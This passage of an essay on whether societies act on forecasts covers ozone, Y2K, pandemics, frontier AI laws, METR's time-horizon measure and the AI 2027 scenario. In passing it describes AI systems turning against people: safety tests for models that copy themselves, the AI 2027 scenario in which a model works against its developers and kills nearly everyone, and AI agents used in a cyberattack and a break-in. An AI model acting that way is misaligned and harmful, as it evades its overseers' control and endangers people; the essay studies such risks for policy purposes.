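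Dahl acknowledges that he looked only at plots that failed, so he can't tell whether informants and tips were also present in plots that succeeded. Suppose, hypothetically, that 11 other domestic plots had succeeded. If eight of those had involved informants or tips, officials would have stopped 89% of the plots with such intelligence and 88% of the plots without it. If none of the 11 had, the figures would be 100% and 68%. Dahl's finding that 66 of 89 failed plots involved informants or tips is compatible with either case. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, a brief on a later project, describes a better design that compares foiled plots with completed ones, using 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries.

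It is also hard to know how many of the foiled plots would have become attacks. The FBI arrested six men from Lackawanna, New York, in 2002 after they had trained with al-Qaeda, but investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended to attack anyone. When an AI developer reports that it caught a dangerous model before release, it will be similarly hard to know whether the model would have caused harm.

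Reinhold adds that leaders need something useful to do with a warning. It is unclear what President Johnson, already fighting in Vietnam, could have done to stop the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 even if he had believed every report. Sculerati points out that military commanders are used to acting on uncertain information, while police officers set it aside because they need a case that will hold up in court. AI regulators who expect companies to sue them are in the police's position, so they may want stronger evidence than the danger justifies.

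Dahl recommends collecting more precise intelligence. Officials can do that and still follow Copple's advice to plan on ambiguous warning, as long as they don't wait for a precise sign before preparing.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere before strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

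Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also last for decades, so the damage would continue long after people stopped using them. When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had yet observed the loss they predicted.

Some governments acted on the prediction anyway. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and US federal agencies banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar limits. These binding limits came within about four years of the forecast, before any disaster had occurred. Complying was fairly cheap, because manufacturers could switch to pump sprays or other propellants. But companies kept using CFCs in refrigerators, foams and electronics, and the chemical industry lobbied successfully against broader regulation for about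 ten years.

The forecast also changed. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979, but at only 2 to 4% in 1984. The lower estimate gave people who wanted to wait for better evidence a reasonable argument.

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly 40%. In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. They later strengthened it, and countries have now phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

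Governments negotiated the Vienna Convention in response to the forecast of ozone depletion. They adopted it in March 1985, about two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. The convention required no cuts in CFCs, but it set up the framework for the Montreal Protocol talks. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of influential events in the history of technology, nevertheless credits the hole with both agreements.

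The hole's effect on the Protocol is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, argued that it had little direct influence, because scientists could not yet explain it and the delegates were relying on models of gradual worldwide ozone loss, which had not predicted the hole. Scientists using research flights over Antarctica found strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole, but they announced their results about two weeks after the signing. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that the hole still mattered because it made the danger vivid and precaution easier to accept, even for delegates who did not officially rely on it.

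DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and stood to gain from selling substitutes. The US Secretary of State, George Shultz, supported a strong treaty in an administration that generally opposed regulation. These other influences make it impossible to say how much weaker the Protocol would have been without the hole. The forecast was enough for the aerosol bans and the framework convention, which came before the hole was reported. The hole and the later proof of its cause more plausibly explain the tougher measures, especially the 1990 decision to end CFC production completely.

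### The year 2000 bug

In the early decades of computing, programmers often saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A computer might therefore read "00" as 1900 and charge a customer a century of interest or reject fresh food as out of date. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned of the problem in 1971, but few managers took notice. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, reached a wider audience with an article in *Computerworld* in September 1993.

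Over the next six years, governments and companies spent heavily on repairs without waiting for a disaster. President Clinton set up a council in February 1998 to oversee repairs, which eventually cost US federal agencies more than $8 billion. Bank regulators required banks to repair and test their systems by set dates. Congress also reduced the legal risk for companies that shared information about their repairs. Estimates of worldwide spending often start at around $300 billion, although they are rough and some of the money paid for upgrades that companies wanted anyway.

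The forecast about the year 2000 bug was unusual in having an exact date and a known remedy, and an organisation that did nothing would suffer from its own neglect. Managers could also turn the forecast into a specific warning sign by running their own code on a test machine with the clock set forward and seeing what broke, so they did not have to trust an expert's estimate of the probability. A few failures arrived early. In the late 1990s, a Michigan grocer's tills crashed because customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

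Knowing the date of the year 2000 bug may have mattered as much as having a remedy. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows, but two months later many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. The WannaCry ransomware then used the flaw to lock computers and demand payment. Wilkinson and colleagues report that it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and that the attack cost the health service £92 million. Hospital managers also had a remedy, but nobody could tell them when the attack would come.

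Little of importance failed on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon temporarily lost data from some spy satellites. A more serious fault, in a computer system at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, went unnoticed for months and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, concluded that much of the spending on the year 2000 bug had been wasteful. Italy, Russia and many small businesses had done comparatively little to prepare and had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries and businesses depended less on old custom-built software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had already made for other customers. They add that companies seldom publicise the faults they fix.

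The sceptics are probably right that some of the later, less urgent repairs were unnecessary. But the experience of a small firm with new computers is weak evidence of what would have happened to a large bank with millions of lines of old code. The quiet start to 2000 can't settle the dispute, because we would expect it whether the repairs worked or were never needed. AI forecasters are in a worse position than de Jager was, since they can offer neither a fixed date nor an agreed remedy. They also can't test the models of 2028 in advance, whereas programmers could test for the bug by setting a computer's clock forward.

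### Pandemics

Governments had many general warnings about pandemics before 2020. Ikani (2024), reviewing Erik Dahl's book *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure*, notes that pandemics ranked among the top threats in risk assessments around the world. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, warned Congress about a worldwide outbreak. But Dahl points out in an interview about the book (Georgetown University Press, *Erik Dahl*, 2023) that Coats also warned of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, environmental change and many other dangers in the same testimony. An official who wanted to act would not have known where to start. Several more prominent warnings followed in the autumn of 2019.

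Governments had made some preparations. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, they revised the International Health Regulations to strengthen countries' duty to report outbreaks. The United States kept a national stockpile of medical supplies, and Britain had a plan for pandemic influenza, which officials tested in an exercise in 2016. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked these two countries as the best prepared in the world. Both then suffered far more deaths per person than many lower-ranked countries. Britain's planning had focused too narrowly on influenza, and the United States had not fully replaced the masks it used in the flu pandemic of 2009. The index could also count plans and laboratories more easily than it could measure leaders' willingness to use them.

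When the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, scientists had already identified the COVID-19 virus and knew that it was spreading between people. Many governments still waited until March to take strong measures, so even such a specific warning was not sufficient. In *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure*, Dahl (2023) blames late and insufficient warnings, but also the Trump administration's aversion to scientific advice and the decentralised American public health system.

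This is consistent with Dahl's second condition, but it also shows a problem with the theory. If the only evidence that leaders were unreceptive is that they failed to act, the theory can explain any outcome. Testing it requires evidence of receptiveness from before the crisis. South Korea provides some. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, the government allowed regulators to approve tests quickly in an emergency. They approved a coronavirus test in early February 2020, about two weeks after the country's first confirmed case. New Zealand also controlled the virus early without comparable experience, although its government had seen hospitals fill up in Italy by the time it closed the border.

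The Covid-19 pandemic led to fewer lasting rules than its scale would suggest. Wilkinson and colleagues report more than 7 million officially counted deaths and estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million total excess deaths. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a new treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, without the United States. It is legally binding on countries that join, but the World Health Organization can't enforce it. The negotiators also postponed the details of how countries would share dangerous viruses. Wilkinson and colleagues object that important provisions, including those on fair access to vaccines and on funding, are missing or non-binding.

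They call the pandemic a failure of governance, which is slightly too harsh. Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and health agencies now test sewage more often, which can reveal a virus even when its level in a community is low. Dahl welcomed the increased testing in 2023, but he did not think the world had become much better at anticipating and stopping pandemics, and he cited the quick spread of mpox in 2022.

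### When a crisis leads to lasting rules

Wilkinson and colleagues compare the pandemic with WannaCry and the financial crisis of 2007–08, and name four factors that help a crisis lead to effective rules. People must see the incident as a shared danger rather than an isolated fault. Someone whose authority others accept must be able to make decisions quickly, and must have existing institutions or legal powers to work through. The main participants need reasons to keep the rules once the shock has passed.

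The financial crisis met these conditions fairly well. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, and regulators broadly understood how the trouble was spreading. Central banks could act immediately, and governments built the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum. Under the board's list of important banks, a bank whose score crosses a threshold now automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. This works much like an if-then commitment, except that regulators can enforce it. The crisis also damaged developing countries' economies, but they had little say in the new system.

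Nuclear accidents show that governments' responses also depend on the kind of harm. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did no measurable harm abroad and led to no treaty. AI Impacts notes that US safety rules were already getting stricter and that utilities had already cancelled many planned reactors, so not all of the later changes in the US can be credited to the accident. In April 1986 the explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe, and within five months governments had negotiated two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. They moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft the texts, and because the Soviet Union was a member. Yet the Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, led only to a non-binding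 action plan.

Governments also act faster when they have a policy ready. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants. The United States and others had drafted it years before governments adopted it in 2016. The response to even a small accident can become a model for later use. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl the industry did the same worldwide.

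An AI crisis might meet few of these conditions. Investigators could struggle to decide whether the model, its developer, a customer or an attacker was at fault. No international body has the standing on AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had on nuclear power in 1986. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance and give AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis.

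That is sensible advice, but the conditions are easier to recognise afterwards than to use in a forecast. For example, people may infer that incentives were aligned just because governments reached an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues also don't use quite the same list throughout. When they explain why the response to the financial crisis succeeded, they replace framing and aligned incentives with equal harm to the major powers and a clear understanding of the cause. They have only three main cases, and almost any list of four factors will fit so few.

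Famous cases are also a biased sample. AI Impacts collected events that activists had used to argue for new rules, so its list probably omits alarming incidents that nobody took up. Studies of such events will tend to exaggerate how often incidents lead to action. Historians are even less likely to write about a forecast that led engineers to make a routine repair, with no accident or public argument, so famous cases may understate how often people act on forecasts.

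The size of a response can also have little to do with what the event showed. AI Impacts rates mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep as having low relevance to the risks of genetically modified crops. But opposition to those crops rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans led to a de facto moratorium in the European Union. Extreme weather is more relevant to climate change, but its effect on climate policy is unclear. An AI incident could likewise lead to strict rules on a technology that had little part in it.

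## Compute thresholds and California's AI bills: laws written from a trend

Like the aerosol bans of the 1970s, the first laws on the most powerful AI models came before the harm that their drafters feared. The US president, the European Union and three US states made rules for such models between October 2023 and July 2026, before any AI system had caused a disaster. The drafters relied largely on the trend that models were becoming more capable as developers trained them with ever more computing power. This trend was enough to get duties to disclose and prepare into law, but in California and New York it wasn't enough to secure duties that would have kept a dangerous model off the market.

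### How a trend became a legal trigger

Training a language model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations. The total for one model is its training compute. For most language models it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the same estimate from an Austrian regulator.

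In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way as training compute grows. In their fit, ten times the compute reduced the error by about 11%. Models with smaller errors also proved better at programming, science and many other tasks. But nobody could predict which new ability would appear at which size, so compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas tests of dangerous abilities need a working model. A compute threshold is a forecast written into law, because it assumes that larger models will be more dangerous and attaches duties to them before anyone has tested them.

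President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set the US threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies training a model above that threshold, or intending to, had to tell the government about their plans, how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The tests included whether the model could help people obtain biological weapons or could copy itself. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in about 12 days at full speed.

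Outside analysts put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, among the strongest models of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The order's general threshold therefore applied only to models that did not yet exist. The order did not restrict those models, and a company could release one that had done badly in its safety tests as long as it reported the results. The order also told the Department of Energy to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, an instruction openly based on a forecast.

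The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and heavier duties. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021. The Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The law then treats the model as a source of systemic risk, roughly meaning large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, attack the model in tests to find dangerous abilities, secure it and report serious incidents. Llama 3.1 falls between the European and American thresholds. If training compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the pace of the early 2020s, it will cover the tenfold gap between them in about 20 months.

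Lawmakers had also heard more specific predictions. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026 (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, 2024). But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably mattered at least as much, since it let politicians try the technology. Because that release was neither a forecast nor a sign of a particular danger, these laws are imperfect evidence that forecasts alone move legislators.

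### Why the thresholds age

As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers cross a fixed threshold, until it covers ordinary models. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. If their efficiency tripled every year, an ability that takes 10^25 training operations today would take about 10^24 in two years, and a model well under the threshold could then have the abilities the threshold was meant to cover. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models but also more of the efficient ones, while lowering it would cover more of both. Neither change would account for the gains that come from using more compute when a model answers.

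The American threshold had little time to become outdated. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 and was supposed to replace the 10^26 figure with its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists it as defunct under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, one of the first models that outside analysts placed above 10^26. A new executive order of June 2026, number 14409, provides for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. According to the text in the Federal Register, it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

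In July 2025 the European threshold still covered all the leading models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), but the experts who had just drafted the safety rules for those models thought it would soon cover far too many. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its powers, for example by updating the number, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or considering capabilities as well as compute. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to lighten the burden on their own firms.

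*Article 51* of the AI Act addresses this difficulty by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, which it can do without a new law. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it still hadn't committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The power to amend the threshold is of little use if developers outgrow it before the Commission can revise it.

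The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed duties for AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that they left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

### A duty to forecast

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. The Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), goes further than a compute threshold by requiring developers to produce their own forecasts.

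Each signatory must divide systemic risks into tiers, say which safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. For example, a company's best model might be able to help a novice with a known pathogen, while the next tier begins where a model can help experts design new ones. The company might estimate a 20% chance of reaching that tier by the end of this year and a 60% chance by the end of next year. Under the Code, companies may give probabilities like these or a range of dates, and they may draw on surveys or on joint forecasts with competitors. They must also state their assumptions and uncertainties, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the document.

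Under other parts of the Code, companies may also forecast general trends in algorithms, compute, data and energy when they analyse a risk. When they review their safety framework, usually once a year, they must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. The Code bases these provisions on the precautionary principle, under which companies should consider where research is heading when the data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

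This is a sensible way to build forecasting into law. The companies that know most about the next model have to write down what they expect, and officials can compare their answers. If three companies expect to reach a dangerous tier within a year and a fourth, with similar models, expects to take five, the AI Office has a reason to ask why. Companies also have to plan safeguards before they need them.

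But the forecast itself doesn't restrict what a company does. Safeguards become due when a model reaches a tier, and the company defines the tiers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that the AI Office enforces the law using definitions that still come partly from the companies. A company could make its forecast look reassuring by setting the next tier far above what its models can do now. The Code also treats information about future developments as subject to change, so the Office would find it hard to fault a company for a wrong estimate. Reviews can also be a year apart, and if capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that time. Companies must review earlier, however, if they have reason to think their framework is no longer adequate.

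Companies seem to be taking the duty into account. METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks that includes a heading for estimated timelines to higher tiers. It is less clear whether the AI Office can make good use of the answers. The drafters warned in 2025 that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of watching the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit. Wasil and colleagues had also recommended, a year earlier, that the US government create an emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities.

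Another gap is that some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them proceed if a rival has already released something unsafe. A company might forecast a dangerous tier correctly, prepare for it, and then relax its limits because a competitor reached it first. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

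### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, would have gone further than disclosure. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and its findings referred to what future AI might make possible, such as new weapons of mass destruction. The bill would have required developers to publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes the bill's mechanism as a form of liability for developers.

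As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the cost condition, unlike the compute condition, would have kept exempting small companies automatically. It would also have exempted anyone who found a way to build a dangerous model for less than $100 million.

Wiener weakened the bill somewhat after advice from industry. He removed the penalty for perjury and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, as Bustamante records, though a smaller board remained. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the critics named in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

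Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a law for California alone might well be justified. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and compute, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and would have applied strict standards to basic functions just because a large system performed them. He wanted a solution based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

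That is a request for a better forecast. But elsewhere in the message, Newsom praised efforts to guard against "demonstrable risks" and cited more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Legislators would therefore have had to guess which kind of evidence would satisfy him.

In a press release on the California State Senate's website, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence. He also noted that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi adds that the bill's main effect would have been to require anyone who spent $100 million on a model to publish a safety plan and follow it, which is hard to distinguish from the safety protocols Newsom said he wanted.

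They are right about the safety plans. If a large model does only harmless things, its developer loses little by writing that down. Newsom's objection is stronger against the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because a company, and possibly a court, would have had to judge that risk with no agreed way to measure it. His message doesn't distinguish between the two duties. It also opens with the fact that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so he may have considered more than the evidence.

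### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom then asked Li and other researchers for the missing analysis, which he called a "science-based trajectory analysis", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had also co-written the article by Bommasani and colleagues that called for strong evidence for highly committal measures, which gave some reason to expect the group to advise waiting.

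The group's final report of June 2025 argues that policy can rest on predictions, modelling and tests as well as observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that one would do great damage. If the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, which the report leaves open, it says the consequences of doing nothing now would be very serious. It also cites growing evidence since the group's March draft that models could help novices towards biological and chemical weapons, some of it from tests that the companies had reported. The report recommends transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and assessments by outsiders. On thresholds, it considers training compute the most attractive single cost measure but prefers to combine it with others.

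Wiener had reintroduced part of his old bill early in 2025 as SB 53, at first mainly to protect whistleblowers and to plan a public computing cluster. After the report, he added duties for developers. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, the kind of trigger Newsom had criticised. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk and respond to it, and must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's Department of Technology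 must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, which partly provides the trajectory analysis Newsom wanted.

The second bill dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, along with the shutdown requirement and the audits. A company must follow its own published framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain test, the state can therefore enforce that promise. But the company can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The two bills had much the same trigger, but the second attached milder duties to it, and the governor signed it after vetoing the first.

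A column in The Progressive objects that California now learns of an AI catastrophe up to fifteen days later and that no government body has the power to do anything about it. This is slightly overstated, given the 24-hour rule and the fines, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a company to switch off a model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53. It drops the ban and cuts the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and adds an oversight office.

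| Duty | Type | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan | Disclose and prepare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Disclose and prepare | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Hire outside auditors | Disclose and prepare | Yes | No | No | No |
| Be able to shut a model down | Constrain | Yes | No | No | No |
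| Do not release at unreasonable risk | Constrain | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In November 2025, after New York's legislature had passed the bill but before Governor Hochul signed it, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to carry out 80 to 90% of a cyberattack on companies and government agencies. The disclosure came too late to prompt the bill, but it could have given Hochul more leverage. The law was weakened anyway, and the ban was dropped. Hochul was also under federal pressure, since Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws a few days before she signed.

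Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's frontier AI bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have prompted it. But Anthropic had demonstrated the cyber abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview earlier that year, which may have influenced the law. Illinois is therefore weaker evidence than the 2023 executive order that a trend alone can lead governments to regulate. All three state laws may be temporary, because a White House framework from March 2026 urges Congress to override state AI laws.

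### The case against laws written from a trend

Critics say compute thresholds burden the wrong models. According to Digital Magazin, an efficient model can have more dangerous abilities than a wasteful one just above the threshold, despite using less compute. A company with a large but harmless translation model has to pay for risk assessments, while a small model that specialises in viruses may escape the requirement. The American order covered that case with a lower threshold for biological data, but lawmakers can write such exceptions only for dangers they have foreseen.

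SB 53's revenue condition creates a different gap. The condition is easy to check and spares small firms the heavier duties, but a start-up with billions in investment and no sales would also avoid them, however capable its model.

Laws about specific harms avoid much of this. A ban on certain deepfakes applies to anyone who makes them, whatever model they use, and a court can identify the victim and what the defendant did. Legislators don't have to guess which abilities models of a given size will have. If the harm never appears, the law burdens almost no one. This approach is better for dangers that are already visible and whose damage a court can repair or punish afterwards.

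Waiting works badly for a first catastrophe, and Newsom himself said California could not wait for one. Legislating afterward would also take time. In California, nearly 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect, even though the duties were mild and the legislature was willing. At the recent pace of progress, legislators who began after a disaster would be writing rules for models far more capable than the one that caused it.

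The thresholds are easiest to defend as a way to select which developers must look for danger. A developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model has to test it and report the findings, which costs little compared with training. The test results can then serve as specific evidence for deciding whether the model needs stricter limits. The EU Code comes closest to this approach. The state laws in California and New York require the testing and reporting but let the developer choose the limits.

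## AI 2027 and METR's time horizons: forecasts that were widely read

Two forecasts of AI progress published in the spring of 2025 were widely read outside the field. METR published its paper on time horizons in March. On 3 April the AI Futures Project, another small nonprofit in Berkeley, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within three years. Developers and official assessors began using METR's measure, and the US vice president apparently read AI 2027. But no limit on what a developer may train or release is visibly linked to either forecast.

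### How METR turns tasks into a trend

For its 2025 paper, METR assembled 170 tasks, ranging from choices that take a programmer a few seconds to projects that take more than a working day. It timed skilled people on most of them, in more than 800 attempts, and used the typical time of the successful attempts as each task's length. METR then fitted a success curve to each AI agent's results and plotted the agent's 50% horizon against the model's release date. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

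Succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that matters. Setting the chance of success to 80% in METR's curve gives

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 0.8, an illustrative value, the 80% horizon is about 18% of the 50% horizon, so GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would shrink to about 24 minutes. METR found that the 80% horizon had been growing at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, so requiring a higher success rate lowers the trend line without making it much flatter.

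The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months for models released since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised the measure in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which uses 228 tasks and has about twice as many tasks that take people eight hours or more as the earlier version. The revised doubling time depends on the starting year. The last two columns below are simple calculations from the revised doubling times, starting from the 320-minute time horizon that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

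| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | When the horizon reaches a month of work (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

Changing the starting year alone moves the date by about 17 months. The shortest period is the best guide if something about AI development changed in 2024, but it includes the fewest models, so chance affects it most.

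In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling choice, which lowered its recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20%. That delays a forecast by only a month at the fastest doubling time. A bigger problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The horizon also depends on which people METR times. Most of them were new to the code they worked on, and when METR tested the effect of this on its own software, the engineers who maintained it worked 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, suggests that the programmers may still have been learning to use the tools, and newer tools are much better. The trial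 is still a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of productivity.

### AI 2027 and its grades

AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over programming and then AI research. During 2027 they progress from automating all coding to superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at every mental task. China steals one of the models, which gives the US government a reason not to slow down. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their newest model is working against them, and someone leaks the evidence to the press. In one ending, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, but a very small group is left with enormous power. Even in this scenario, people face the decision whether to slow down because of a specific warning sign, although the trend had been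 visible to them for years.

*AI 2027* made many predictions that were precise enough to check. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. At 65%, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

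AI companies' revenue grew faster than AI 2027 predicted. Its prediction of how much AI would speed up programmers scored badly, partly because METR's trial, published after the scenario, led the forecasters to lower their estimate of the initial speed-up. AI 2027 also put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the forecasters now estimate that the gap between the leading American companies is two months at most. A closer race makes the scenario's slowdown ending harder to reach, because a company with a two-month lead can't pause for long without losing it.

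Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, and his colleagues gave themselves a poor mark on the main question and published the numbers, which eases the concern that forecasters who grade themselves may be lenient. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that newer programming tools had brought progress closer to the original scenario.

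AI 2027 based its dates partly on METR's time horizons, which it extrapolated on the assumption that each doubling would take less time than the one before. Anyone who treats the two forecasts as independent will therefore count some of the evidence twice.

### What the vice president said

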